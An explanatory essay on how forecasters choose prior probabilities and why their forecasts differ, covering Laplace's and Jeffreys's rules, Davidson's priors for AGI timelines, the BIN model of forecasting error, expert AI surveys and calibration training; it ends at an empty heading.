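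An image from Thomas Bayes gives the formula without calculus. A ball rolled onto a table is equally likely to stop anywhere from left to right, and its distance from the left edge stands for the unknown rate. Each trial is another ball, and the event happens if that ball stops to the left of the first one. If the first ball stopped 30% of the way across, the event happens 30% of the time. After n trials, n + 1 balls divide the table into n + 2 gaps. Someone who knows the order of the balls but not their positions should think the next ball equally likely to land in any gap, because it is as likely as any other ball to end up leftmost, second from the left, and so on. If k balls lie to the left of the first one, k + 1 of the gaps do too, so the probability is (k + 1)/(n + 2). After three sunrises in three days, the rule gives 80% for a fourth, while the plain fraction would give 100%.

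Harold Jeffreys, a British geophysicist and statistician, proposed a different rule in 1946. He wanted people to reach the same beliefs whether they described the unknown quantity as a rate, odds or on any other scale, which would remove the courier's conflict between speed and duration. For a yes-or-no event with a fixed number of trials, his rule produces a Beta(½, ½) prior and an estimate of (k + ½)/(n + 1). This prior has the same mean as Laplace's, 50%, but puts more weight near 0% and 100%. It gives a probability of about 6% to rates below 1%, compared with 1% under Laplace's prior. Jeffreys's rule also depends on the plan for collecting data. Someone who intends to watch until the event first happens gets a different prior from someone who intends to watch for a hundred years, even if their records so far are identical.

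### When the event has never happened

With a Beta(a, b) prior and n trials without the event, the estimated probability of the event on the next trial is a/(a + b + n). As n grows, every forecaster's estimate falls and the differences between estimates approach zero, but the ratio of any two forecasters' estimates approaches the ratio of their values of a.

| Trials without the event | Laplace | Jeffreys | Difference (percentage points) | Ratio |
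|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 8.3% | 4.5% | 3.8 | 1.83 |
| 100 | 0.98% | 0.50% | 0.49 | 1.98 |
| 10,000 | 0.010% | 0.005% | 0.005 | 2.00 |

The two rules give the same probability before any trials and different probabilities afterward. The difference in percentage points soon shrinks, but the ratio rises toward 2, because for large n it approaches the ratio of the two a values, 1 and ½. This is compatible with the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, which guarantees that differences between probabilities will vanish but not that their ratios will approach 1. An insurer who charges in proportion to the probability would still charge twice as much under one rule as under the other after ten thousand years without an event.

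The ratio can be much larger than 2. A forecaster who suspects that the event is close to impossible might start from Beta(0.01, 0.99), which has a mean of 1%. As more trials pass without the event, this forecaster's estimate approaches a hundredth of Laplace's and stays there. The two forecasters of the courier's parcels would agree more closely because both had a = 1. After a thousand undamaged parcels, their estimates would differ by only 2%. In the extreme case of a = 0, which amounts to using the observed fraction of events as the estimate, a single trial without the event produces an estimate of zero.

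These ratios shrink quickly once events occur. After one occurrence in a long record, Laplace's estimate is 1.33 times Jeffreys's, and after ten it is 1.05 times. A single occurrence also reduces the hundredfold gap to a factor of about two. Disagreement about rare events therefore lasts mainly because the events have not occurred, and more years without one reduce it much less than an occurrence would.

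### Where the record begins

Two people can apply Laplace's rule correctly and still get probabilities that differ a hundredfold if they start counting at different times. Suppose they are estimating the probability that civilization will collapse worldwide next year. One thinks that nuclear weapons changed the situation so much that only the years since then count, and uses a 70-year record. The rule gives 1/72, or 1.4%. The other counts 10,000 years, from roughly the beginnings of farming, and gets 1/10,002, or 0.01%. For a collapse within the next hundred years, the rule gives the first person 58% and the second 1%.

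Each choice depends on a belief about the world. The longer record is relevant if the main dangers are ones people have always faced, such as plague and famine, but much less relevant if the main danger is a recent invention. Laplace's rule doesn't distinguish these cases, so forecasters have to use the general experience they were trying to leave out.

### A prior for artificial general intelligence

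Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, openly uses that experience. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds AI safety research. It is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that founded the field of AI. Each year this person learns only how much effort went into AI research and whether AGI exists yet. Davidson asks what probability they should give, in 2021, to AGI arriving by 2036. The numbers that follow are historical, since they leave out what AI systems could already do in 2021 and everything since.

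Laplace's rule gives a probability of 20%, based on 64 years of failure from 1956 to 2020. Davidson rejects this because in 1956 the same rule would have given the founders a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten. These early figures also depend on the length of a trial. The ten-year figure falls to 83% if a trial lasts two years and rises to 99% if it lasts a month. Ambitious research projects seldom succeed at once, but a neutral prior excludes this and all other background knowledge.

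Davidson therefore keeps the Beta distribution but chooses its settings by judgment. The most important setting is the *first-trial probability*, a/(a + b), the chance of success in the first year of trying. He draws on four comparison classes to choose it.

| Comparison class | First-trial probability it suggests | How informative Davidson found it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/300 (conservative) or 1/50 (optimistic) | Most |
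| Technologies that transform work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| High-impact technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020 | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

The class he trusted most was a list of eleven scientific and technological successes, which had taken a median of 75 years. The list leaves out failures, so his conservative estimate was a 25% chance of AGI within a century of effort, which corresponds to 1/300. The mathematical conjectures had the best data, but he doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. He settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with a central value of 1/300. He called all four arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more.

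Davidson usually sets a to 1, so a first-trial probability of 1/300 means a Beta(1, 299) prior. After 64 failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1/364, and the chance by 2036 is about 4%. A first-trial probability of 1/100 gives 9% by 2036, and 1/1,000 gives 1.5%. In the last case, the 64 failures lower the yearly estimate only from 1/1,000 to 1/1,064. He concludes that, within his framework, a probability much below 5% comes from the belief that AGI was always likely to take centuries, and that the failures so far contribute very little. The same conclusion applies to many arguments about long-delayed inventions.

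The other settings matter less once the first-trial probability is low. Using Jeffreys's value of ½ for a, instead of Laplace's 1, lowers the central figure from 4.2% to 3.6%. The drop is much less than half because 64 years is a short record compared with the roughly 300 years built into the prior. Davidson preferred values of a between ½ and 1 after considering how much a failed effort should change someone's estimate. If a person starts at 1/100 and then sees 50 years of failure, a value of 0.1 lowers the estimate to 1/600, which he thought was far too much, while a value of 10 barely changes it.

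Davidson's treatment of the start date partly settles the dispute between 70 years and 10,000. Starting in 2000, when by his reckoning computing power comparable to a human brain's first became affordable, raises the probability by 2036 from 4.2% to 4.8%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the theory that people have always tried to save themselves work, lowers it to 0.22%. But that last figure comes from counting a year in the Bronze Age the same as a year in the 1990s. When Davidson weighted each year by a rough measure of technological progress, the seven millennia before 1956 counted as only 139 trials, and the probability rose to 3.1%. Forecasters could discount early years in the same way for other inventions if they had some measure of how hard people were trying.

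Davidson also defined trials by research effort instead of calendar years, because each year contains more effort than the last if the number of AI researchers is growing unusually fast. Counting each 1% increase in the total years of work that researchers had put in as a trial doubled his central estimate to 8%. A third definition, a 1% increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system, raised it to 15%, because he expected chips to get cheaper and budgets to grow. Part of that increase came from giving more weight to late start dates.

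To combine the definitions, he gave each an initial weight of 30% and left 10% for the possibility that AGI can never exist. He then used Bayes' rule to adjust the weights for the fact that AGI had not arrived by 2020. If the chance of no AGI by then was 50% under one model and 25% under another, the first model's weight doubles relative to the second's. The combined estimate was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. He got 1% by 2036 with pessimistic settings throughout and 18% with optimistic ones. All of these settings seemed defensible to him on the same evidence, and he wrote that other people using his framework would get different results.

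### Objections to the method

AI research doesn't look like a series of independent attempts with a constant chance of success. Engineers build on earlier work, so AGI was surely less likely in 1957 than in 1970, but Davidson's basic model makes the first year the most likely. One of his answers to this objection, in his reply to a review by Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, is a variant in which AGI needs several independent achievements. If he holds the chance of success in the first century fixed, this variant lowers the probability in the early decades and raises it later. His central estimate for 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred.

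The answer works only because Davidson's isolated forecaster doesn't know how many achievements are still missing. Someone who knew that three independent achievements remained, after 64 years without any of them, would get 0.8% instead of the 20% that Laplace's rule gives. Davidson deliberately leaves out that kind of evidence so that people can add it to his starting point later. But even a modest addition, such as ruling out AGI before the end of 2025, lowers the central estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%.

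A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an illustrated guide to Davidson's report, objected that nobody can say what a "first trial" at building AGI would be, let alone give it a sensible probability or infer the chances of later trials from it. Davidson's report suggests that a forecaster can ignore trials, ask how likely success would be within 50 or 100 years of effort, and work backward to the setting that produces that answer. This question is easier to understand, but the forecaster still has to answer it from experience.

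One objection is that the same method would make the philosopher's stone seem likely to turn up soon. Davidson replies that alchemy deserves a lower first-trial probability, an earlier start date and more weight on the possibility that it can't be done. That is reasonable, but the framework then relies on the user's prior opinion of alchemy to reach a sensible result. His reviewers proposed comparison classes that he hadn't used, including ancient ambitions, such as immortality and flying to the moon. Another was the time between the first idea of a technology and its realization, as with computers from Babbage to Turing. He wasn't sure what probabilities these would suggest.

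One reader of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, Davidson's forum post announcing the work, wanted a prior that put AI's arrival much closer to the present. The reader argued that if the number of people asking when AI will arrive grows exponentially until it arrives, most of them live near the end of the wait, so someone asking is probably near the end too. This argument also uses indifference, because it treats the questioner as equally likely to be anyone who ever asks. The answer will change depending on whether that group is, for example, people who have heard of AI or people who have tried to forecast it.

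In a 2023 review of forecasting models, the research organization Epoch AI rated Davidson's the best of those that took an outside view, but its staff disagreed about how far to trust it. When asked to divide their trust among five models, three staff members gave Davidson's 50%, 15% and 8%. Timeline forecasts now draw on much more direct evidence about AI systems, but people still have to decide how much weight to give a prior like Davidson's relative to that evidence.

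The report's most lasting contribution is to make the parts of a prior visible. If two people use its method and get 2% and 15%, they can check whether they differ over the comparison class, the start date or the definition of a trial. They couldn't do that if each had only cited experience. Davidson came to distrust priors that rely on simplicity or symmetry, and advised people to base theirs on reference classes wherever possible. For example, if a building has stood for a month, Laplace's rule suggests that it will stand for about another month, but anyone who has seen other buildings would expect it to stand much longer.

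### Is there only one rational answer?

Although neutral rules fail, a single correct prior may still exist that nobody has found. According to *uniqueness*, a body of evidence supports exactly one probability for any claim, so two people with the same evidence and different probabilities cannot both be fully rational. *Permissivism* is the view that evidence sometimes allows more than one rational probability. Harsanyi's position that differences in probability should come only from differences in information fits naturally with uniqueness but doesn't require it, because people could share a prior that was only one of several rational ones.

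In 2005, the philosopher Roger White gave what is probably the best argument for uniqueness. To adapt it to probabilities, suppose a forecaster thinks the evidence permits both 1% and 18% for AGI by 2036, and is offered a pill that will make them sincerely believe one of these numbers, chosen at random. If either number would be rational, weighing the evidence has no obvious advantage over taking the pill. Yet few people would trust a forecast that came from a pill, which suggests that they don't regard both numbers as equally well supported.

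Permissivists can point to the choices Davidson had to make. A careful reader could give more weight to the mathematical conjectures than he did without getting a fact wrong or breaking any rule of probability. If only one set of weights is rational, something must make it the rational one, and indifference, Laplace's rule and Jeffreys's rule have all failed to do so. Miriam Schoenfield, another philosopher, has answered the worry about arbitrariness by arguing that people normally think their own way of weighing evidence is more likely than the alternatives to lead them to the truth. They therefore have a reason to refuse the pill, which would bypass their standards, even if they accept that somebody with other standards can be rational too.

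Neither argument is decisive. People spoke grammatically long before anyone wrote a grammar, so the lack of a known rule for priors is weak evidence that there is none. Schoenfield's answer is also harder to accept for a forecaster who realizes that a different career would have given them different standards and just as much confidence in them. For events without precedent, permissivism seems closer to how careful people behave, but uniqueness could be true without helping them, because they would have no way to recognize the one correct prior. Some philosophers think forecasters should hold a set of probabilities instead of a single one.

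Uniqueness and permissivism have different implications for a forecaster who said 1% and learns that an equally careful colleague with the same evidence says 18%. If uniqueness is true, at least one of them has made a mistake, so each has some reason to suspect their own reasoning and move toward the other's estimate. If permissivism is true, both may have reasoned well, and neither has to change their estimate because of the disagreement alone.

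## How much disagreement comes from priors, and how much from information, noise or wording?

We assumed that the forecaster who said 1% and the colleague who said 18% had the same evidence. In practice, people comparing forecasts seldom know whether they do. Two probabilities can differ because the forecasters started from different priors, know different facts, or interpret the same facts differently. One of them may also have been careless that day or have understood the question differently. The remedy depends on the cause, which can't be determined from the two probabilities alone.

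### Why the final number hides the prior

Suppose an inspector finds a crack in an old bridge, and two engineers estimate the probability that the city will close the bridge this year. One says 50% and the other says 10%. Their odds, 1 and 1/9, differ by a factor of nine. At least three different histories could have produced exactly these estimates.

| What differs | First engineer: prior odds × likelihood ratio | Second engineer: prior odds × likelihood ratio |
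|---|---|---|
| Only the priors | 1/9 × 9 = 1 | 1/81 × 9 = 1/9 |
| Only the reading of the crack | 1/18 × 18 = 1 | 1/18 × 2 = 1/9 |
| Both, in opposite directions | 1/36 × 36 = 1 | 1/9 × 1 = 1/9 |

In the first row, the engineers give the crack the same weight but started at 10% and 1.2%. In the second, both started at about 5%, but one gives the crack far more weight. In the third, the engineer who ended up more worried started at 2.7%, and the other started at 10%. The ratio between their final odds is the ratio between their prior odds multiplied by the ratio between their likelihood ratios. Someone who knows only that their final odds differ by a factor of nine can't work out either of those two ratios.

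It would help to ask each engineer what probability they would have given before the inspection, and how common such a crack is among bridges that close and among bridges that stay open. Suppose the first engineer recalls a prior of 10%, and thinks that 60% of bridges about to close have such a crack, compared with 15% of the others. The likelihood ratio is then 4, and the posterior should be 31%. The engineer said 50%, so something else affected the answer, perhaps a fact about the city's budget or a mistake.

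People remember their old opinions badly once they know what happened next, so it is better to ask the engineers for their priors before the inspection. They could then exchange everything they know and answer again. If the gap between their answers closes, it came from information, and if it doesn't, they can compare likelihood ratios. Asking each engineer again a month later, with no news in between, would show how much their answers drift for no reason.

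### Bias, information and noise

Few forecasters have ever answered so many questions about one event. Researchers with a long record of resolved forecasts can instead use a statistical method that compares the forecasts with the outcomes. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) call their method the BIN model and explain its three parts with a game in which someone tosses two fair coins and forecasters estimate the chance of two heads.

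Suppose forecasters estimate the probability that two fair coins will both land heads. A forecaster who knows nothing about the tosses should always say 25%. One who sees the first coin should say 50% after a head and 0% after a tail, and this variation comes from *information*. One who wrongly believes that the coins land heads 60% of the time will say 36%. This error is *bias*, a systematic tendency to go too high or too low. Another forecaster mistakes the toss of an unrelated coin for the first toss and also says 50% or 0%. That variation is *noise*, scatter in judgments unrelated to the outcome.

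The informed forecaster and the noisy one both answer 50% half the time and 0% the other half, so we can tell them apart only by comparing their answers with the outcomes. Over many rounds, the informed forecaster's Brier score averages 0.125 and the noisy one's averages 0.25. Saying 25% every time would score 0.19, so the noisy forecaster would do better without the misleading clue.

Real questions don't come with coins, so Satopää and colleagues suppose that each event depends on a hidden quantity, the sum of all the signals for and against it. The event happens if this sum is above zero. A forecaster picks up some of the real signals and some irrelevant ones, and forms an impression of the total. Write Z* for the hidden quantity and Z for the impression, both with normal bell-curve distributions, and with the variance of Z* set to 1. Then

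bias = mean of Z − mean of Z*

information = covariance of Z and Z*

noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z*.

The model measures information as a covariance, which is how far two quantities move together. It runs from 0, for someone who knows nothing, to 1, for someone who knows everything. The model assumes that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise. Forecasters who knew about their bias and noise would correct for them before answering, and nobody could then detect either from the answers.

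Satopää and colleagues used yes-or-no questions from the Good Judgment Project's tournament. Each question had been open for at most 180 days, and they took each person's forecast 30 days before it resolved. They arranged the questions so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo, and such changes happened about 19% of the time. They compared untrained forecasters with trained ones, people working alone with people in teams, and superforecasters with both ordinary teams and untrained individuals. Each comparison covered between 87 and 191 questions.

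The next table gives the improvement in each comparison as a percentage of the weaker group's Brier score. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the part of the improvement that came from noise.

| Comparison | Less bias | More information | Less noise | Noise's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, individuals | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% | 89% |
| Training, teams | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% | 82% |
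| Teamwork, untrained people | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% | 59% |
| Teamwork, trained people | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% | 45% |
| Superforecasters against trained teams | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% | 51% |
| Superforecasters against untrained individuals | 15.0% | 8.1% | 23.5% | 50% |

Noise reduction contributed most to the gain every time. This surprised the researchers because the Project's staff had designed the training to correct biases such as neglect of base rates, and earlier accounts of superforecasters had stressed their skill at spotting subtle clues. Satopää and colleagues suggest that starting from a base rate also makes people's estimates less noisy. They calculate that removing all noise from the weaker groups' forecasts would cut their Brier scores by about half, roughly twice as much as removing all bias.

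The percentages depend partly on a convention. Accurate information helps little when forecasts are very noisy, so the value of improving one component depends on whether the others have already improved. Satopää and colleagues calculated each component's contribution in all six possible orders of improvement and averaged the results. In one of their examples, a group goes from pure guesswork to perfect foresight, and its Brier score falls from 0.5 to 0. Better information accounts for none of that gain if it comes first and half if noise is removed first, so its average share is a quarter.

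### Can noise contain priors?

The BIN model divides up forecasters' errors rather than their disagreement, and its definition of noise is broad, so its results don't show that about half of disagreement is meaningless. The model has one bias setting for each group and treats the group's members as interchangeable. If one member habitually expects change and another habitually expects the status quo, their average may be about right, and the model counts the difference between them as noise. Some of this noise could therefore be stable differences in priors. The model also counts overconfidence as noise, even when a person consistently exaggerates every forecast.

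Satopää and colleagues acknowledge that the noise term might absorb effects they hadn't modeled. In their favor, the method recovered the right values from simulated data. It also picked out the right component in a pilot experiment in which they deliberately gave people more information, random errors or one-sided errors. Nor does it credit noise reduction with every improvement. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) applies it to versions of a language model trained to forecast under different scoring rules. One version gained mostly from information and hardly at all from noise, and in two others noise got worse and canceled part of the gains. (The components add up to the improvement that the BIN model estimates, which in that case differed from the observed one by one to two percent of the original Brier score.)

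Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein give a more detailed division in their 2021 book *Noise*. *Level noise* is the difference between people's average judgments, as when some judges pass longer sentences on average than others. *Pattern noise* is the variation that remains because judges respond differently to particular kinds of case, as when a generally lenient judge is severe with repeat shoplifters. *Occasion noise* is the variation in one person's judgments of the same case, depending on mood, fatigue or what they saw just before.

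The book's main example is a study in which 208 American federal judges chose sentences for the same 16 imaginary cases. The average sentence was seven years, and the judges' sentences for a single case had a standard deviation of 3.4 years. Level noise and pattern noise each contributed 2.4 years, which combine to give 3.4 because their squares add up. Each judge sentenced each case only once, so the figure for pattern noise includes occasion noise.

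In forecasting, level noise looks much like a difference in general priors. Someone who remembers fifty failed predictions of upheaval will give low probabilities to most new technologies. Pattern noise looks like a different choice of reference class on a particular question, or private information about it. Of the three, only occasion noise is clearly worthless. The sentencing study measured differences between judges without using correct answers, and researchers can do the same with forecasts that nobody can yet score. To separate out occasion noise, they also have to ask the same people twice. If someone gives an event 2% in March and 8% in April without learning anything new, a fourfold gap between two people may not reflect different priors.

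Even a steady and honest forecaster may report a probability that differs from their belief when there is a prize to win. In the last ten days before a question closed, superforecasters became more biased than ordinary teams because they gave probabilities that were too close to zero. Satopää and colleagues suspect that some of them believed 5% but reported 0.5%. Doing so slightly improves the score if the event doesn't happen, and a forecaster who cares only about finishing first may accept the risk of a worse score if it does.

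### How much do experts disagree, compared with how unsure they are?

Most forecasts about AI in 2030 or 2040 have no outcomes yet, so researchers can't apply the BIN model to them. They can still compare the disagreement between experts with each expert's own uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) did this for 339 specialists from universities, AI companies and policy organizations, whom the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute surveys about once a month. Across the questions that let experts express uncertainty, 49% of the variation came from individual experts' uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between experts.

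For each question, such as the share of American work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, each expert gave a middle estimate, a low value they thought the answer had a 25% chance of falling below, and a high value they thought it had a 25% chance of exceeding. The researchers fitted a probability distribution to each expert's three numbers and mixed these distributions into one pooled distribution. The pooled variance is the average of the variances of the experts' distributions plus the variance of their means.

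If one expert expects 10% and another 30%, each with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the average variance within experts is 100. Their means are each 10 points from the average of 20%, so the variance between experts is also 100, and disagreement makes up half of the total variance. If both experts halved their standard deviations, disagreement would make up 80% of the total, even though their estimates would be no further apart. The 51% therefore measures disagreement relative to the experts' own uncertainty, and on its own it is little guide to how large the disagreement is.

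For work hours in 2030, experts' own uncertainty made up 53% of the variance, and disagreement among them made up the rest. A quarter of them gave a middle estimate of 9% or less, and another quarter gave 30% or more. Disagreement made up somewhat more of the variance, 59%, in forecasts of the share of new drug sales in 2030 that would come from drugs discovered with AI. Murphy and colleagues caution that fitting curves to a few numbers requires assumptions, especially about extreme outcomes, so they also report the raw ranges.

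A split of this kind would hide most of the disagreement about a rare event. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a probability of 0.1% and another gives it 10%. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p is p × (1 − p), which averages 0.045 for these two forecasters. The variance between their probabilities is only 0.0025, or 5% of the total, even though one probability is 100 times the other.

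The panel's split separates the experts' own uncertainty from the disagreement between them, and neither part is noise in the sense of the BIN model. The experts state their uncertainty openly, and their disagreement mixes priors, private information, readings of the evidence and carelessness. Their written explanations give some hints about which of these matters most. One expert thought that the two and a half years since ChatGPT's release gave no reason to expect rapid progress over the next five. Another called the last three years of progress immense and thought highly autonomous systems could follow in the next five. They drew opposite lessons from nearly the same period, as the two factory inspectors did from months without complaints. But they may also have held different opinions of AI before ChatGPT appeared, and the panel didn't ask for those.

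### The pace of AI or its effects?

Conditional questions can help separate the sources of a disagreement further. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used them to find out why economists differ about AI's effect on the American economy. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued in 2025 that people mostly agreed on the economics but disagreed about how fast AI would improve. If so, people asked to imagine the same AI systems should give similar economic forecasts.

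The researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy organizations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents read three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. The moderate scenario is in between. Respondents gave a probability for each scenario and forecast the economy under each scenario and overall.

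Economists disagreed about AI itself. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario a probability below 17%, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. But these differences had little effect on their economic forecasts. About 84% of the total variance in forecasts of economic growth for 2030 came from each economist's own uncertainty. Another 16% came from disagreement about growth within a scenario, and only 0.3% from disagreement about which scenario would happen.

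The last figure is so small because economists expected similar growth in all three scenarios. Their median forecasts were 2.0% a year with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate and 3.3% with rapid, and the middle half of forecasts for the rapid scenario ranged from 2.9% to 4.5%. An economist who moves 20 percentage points of probability from slow to rapid therefore raises their expected growth by only about a quarter of a point. If they expected rapid progress to bring growth of 30% a year, as some writers on AI have discussed, the same shift would raise their forecast by more than five points. The finding depends on economists' shared view that even very capable AI would change growth only moderately, and it would not hold for people without that view.

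One step in the calculation works against Cunningham. Karger and colleagues collected full ranges only for the rapid scenario and for the overall forecast, so they had to combine slow and moderate progress into a single scenario. Two economists who agree on all the economics but differ about whether progress will be slow or moderate would then appear to disagree about growth within that combined scenario. The effect is probably small, because the median forecasts for slow and moderate progress differ by only 0.6 points. Even if half the economists had been certain of slow progress and half of moderate progress, that would account for about 4% of the total variance, well below the 16%.

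A harder problem is that people may imagine different things when they read the same scenario. Each scenario covers research, writing, business and robots, and Karger and colleagues told respondents that progress might be uneven. An economist who pictures "rapid" AI as excellent software and clumsy robots will forecast less growth than one who pictures both working perfectly, and the calculation will count this as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues assumed that respondents understood the scenarios in broadly the same way, and thought the written explanations supported this. They also had to drop between 11% and 21% of the economists' answers, depending on the question, because the overall and rapid forecasts were inconsistent with each other.

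Those explanations refer mostly to historical growth rates, slow adoption of earlier technologies, an aging population and government policy. Karger and colleagues conclude that economists' forecasts depend more on their priors about economies and institutions than on the AI scenario they were asked to imagine. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, reports that some economists doubted a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever had. Respondents whose growth forecasts were in the top fifth wrote more about scientific breakthroughs. The doubters compare AI with past growth in rich countries, while the respondents with high forecasts reason mainly from what they expect AI to do.

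Economists disagreed less about growth in 2030, relative to their own uncertainty, than the expert panel did about most AI questions. One reason may be that good records of growth go back decades, while figures on the use of generative AI cover only a few years. Half of the economists' overall growth forecasts for 2030 lay between 2% and 3%. The economists disagreed more where past records were less useful. Disagreement within scenarios made up 12% of the variance in their forecasts of labor force participation (the share of adults who work or are looking for work) in 2030, but 40% in 2050. The comparison between the economists and the expert panel is only suggestive, because the two surveys covered different topics and collected different percentiles.

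### The same question in different words

The wording of a question can also affect a person's answer, although all these methods assume that the answer reflects an opinion about the event. In late 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked them about full automation in two ways. Some estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others considered several particular jobs, then estimated when every occupation would become fully automatable. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

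An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better than people should also be able to do every occupation. Each researcher was randomly assigned the question about tasks or the one about occupations, so differences in priors or information between the two groups can't be the main cause of the 69-year gap. Perhaps "every task" makes people think of things that software does well, while thinking about a surgeon or a plumber reminds them of the awkward parts of the job. If so, the wording affected which comparison cases came to mind, much as careers and reading do.

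Some questions can be read in two ways. For the question about the pace of AI, the expert panel forecast how panelists would classify the state of AI in 2030, and the average expert gave "rapid" 23%. Murphy and colleagues treat this as a probability, but a respondent might have thought the question was about the share of panelists who would choose "rapid". Someone who is sure that 30% of panelists will choose it, and that most will choose something else, would answer 30% if giving the share and nearly zero if giving the probability.

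A flaw that affects all forecasters the same way is harder to notice because it creates no disagreement. When the panel forecast the share of work hours assisted by AI, respondents saw a current figure of 2%, taken from an early draft of an economics paper. A later draft gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median forecast for 2030, 18%, is nine times the figure they saw but only about 4.4 times the revised one. Nobody knows whether seeing 4.1% would have shifted the whole panel's forecasts, and the split between uncertainty and disagreement can't show it.

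The format of the answer matters most for tiny probabilities. A person who thinks an event has one chance in 5,000 but must answer in whole percentages can choose only 0%, which would mean it is impossible, or 1%, which is fifty times too high. In an experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute, members of the public who answered in percentages gave a median of a few percent for the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. Others saw examples of rare events and answered in the form "1 in X", and their median was below one in a million. The examples may have affected the answers as much as the format did, and practiced forecasters' answers might have differed less between formats. But the two medians differ more than ten thousandfold, far more than the hundredfold gaps that people usually attribute to priors.

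## What does calibration training achieve?

Few people compare the probabilities they state with what happens. A mechanic who is "80% sure" of each diagnosis could be right 65% of the time for years without noticing. In calibration training, people answer questions that have known answers, state how confident they are in each answer, and then see how often they were right at each level of confidence. Someone who learns that they are right only 65% of the time when they say 80% can start saying 65% when they feel that sure.

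### What trainees do

Some courses also teach techniques for finding the right number. *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024) describes a commercial online course that takes three to four hours. Trainees judge true-or-false statements, such as whether Mars is farther from Earth than Venus is. They also give ranges that they are 90% sure contain some number, such as the year Shakespeare was born. To check a confidence of 70%, they imagine choosing between winning $1,000 if their answer is right and spinning a wheel that pays out $1,000 70% of the time. Anyone who would rather spin the wheel is less than 70% sure. Trainees then assume that their answer is wrong and look for plausible reasons why.

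Drills with trivia questions teach people to report their confidence accurately. The Good Judgment Project's training dealt more with how to arrive at a probability, and also tried to improve forecasters' priors. Its main advice, according to *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019), was to consider several reference classes before turning to the details of the event, and to average the estimates when polls, models or experts supply more than one. The training also covered updating on new evidence and common errors of judgment, and took an hour at most.

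### What the trials found

In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people make 200 probability estimates in each of 11 sessions and gave them detailed feedback after each one. The participants improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions showed the same pattern. The skill carried over modestly to several related tasks but not to two others.

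The Good Judgment Project ran much larger trials, in which people forecast real events. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first year, when the Project randomly assigned 1,593 people to work alone, to work alone but see how others were forecasting, or to work in teams. Within each arrangement, some people received the probability training, some practiced imagining alternative scenarios, and the rest received no training. The Project added up the squared errors for every possible outcome, so its Brier scores run from 0 to 2, and a forecast on a yes-or-no question scores twice what it would if only the error on "yes" counted.

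Among people working alone that year, probability training improved the average score from 0.44 to 0.40 for forecasts made in a question's first week, and from 0.31 to 0.29 in its last week. Fresh news helped much more than training, since untrained people scored much better in the last week than trained people did in the first. The scenario exercises also improved accuracy, though Mellers and colleagues found them less effective than probability training. When the Project later looked only at people who had answered more than 30 questions that year, the two kinds of training were equally effective.

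The Project repeated the comparison in each of its four tournaments. Among these more active forecasters, people with probability training had Brier scores 10%, 12%, 6% and 7% better than untrained people in successive years. Each group had between 97 and 205 people. Later versions of the training added some political science, such as how leaders and international institutions behave, but forecasters who used these ideas to explain their forecasts were no more accurate. Taking part in an earlier tournament made no significant difference either, although people who revised their forecasts more often did better.

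Each tournament lasted about nine months, and forecasters who had received an hour of training were still ahead at the end. The trials don't show how long a single session would help without reminders, because forecasters could reread the material whenever they liked, and those who returned for another year stayed in the same group.

Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, measured overconfidence in 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made on 344 questions during the first three years of the competition. They compared the probabilities people gave to the outcomes they considered most likely with how often those outcomes occurred.

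| Group | Average confidence | How often right | Overconfidence (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| In a team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| In a team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training roughly halved overconfidence among people working alone, but they were only slightly overconfident to begin with. An earlier review had put typical overconfidence at about 9 points. The Project's forecasters were volunteers, most of them with postgraduate degrees, and they could see their scores on a leaderboard. Their worst errors came when they felt certain. Outcomes they called 100% likely happened only 84% of the time, while those they called 95% likely happened 90% of the time.

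### Better judgment or lower confidence?

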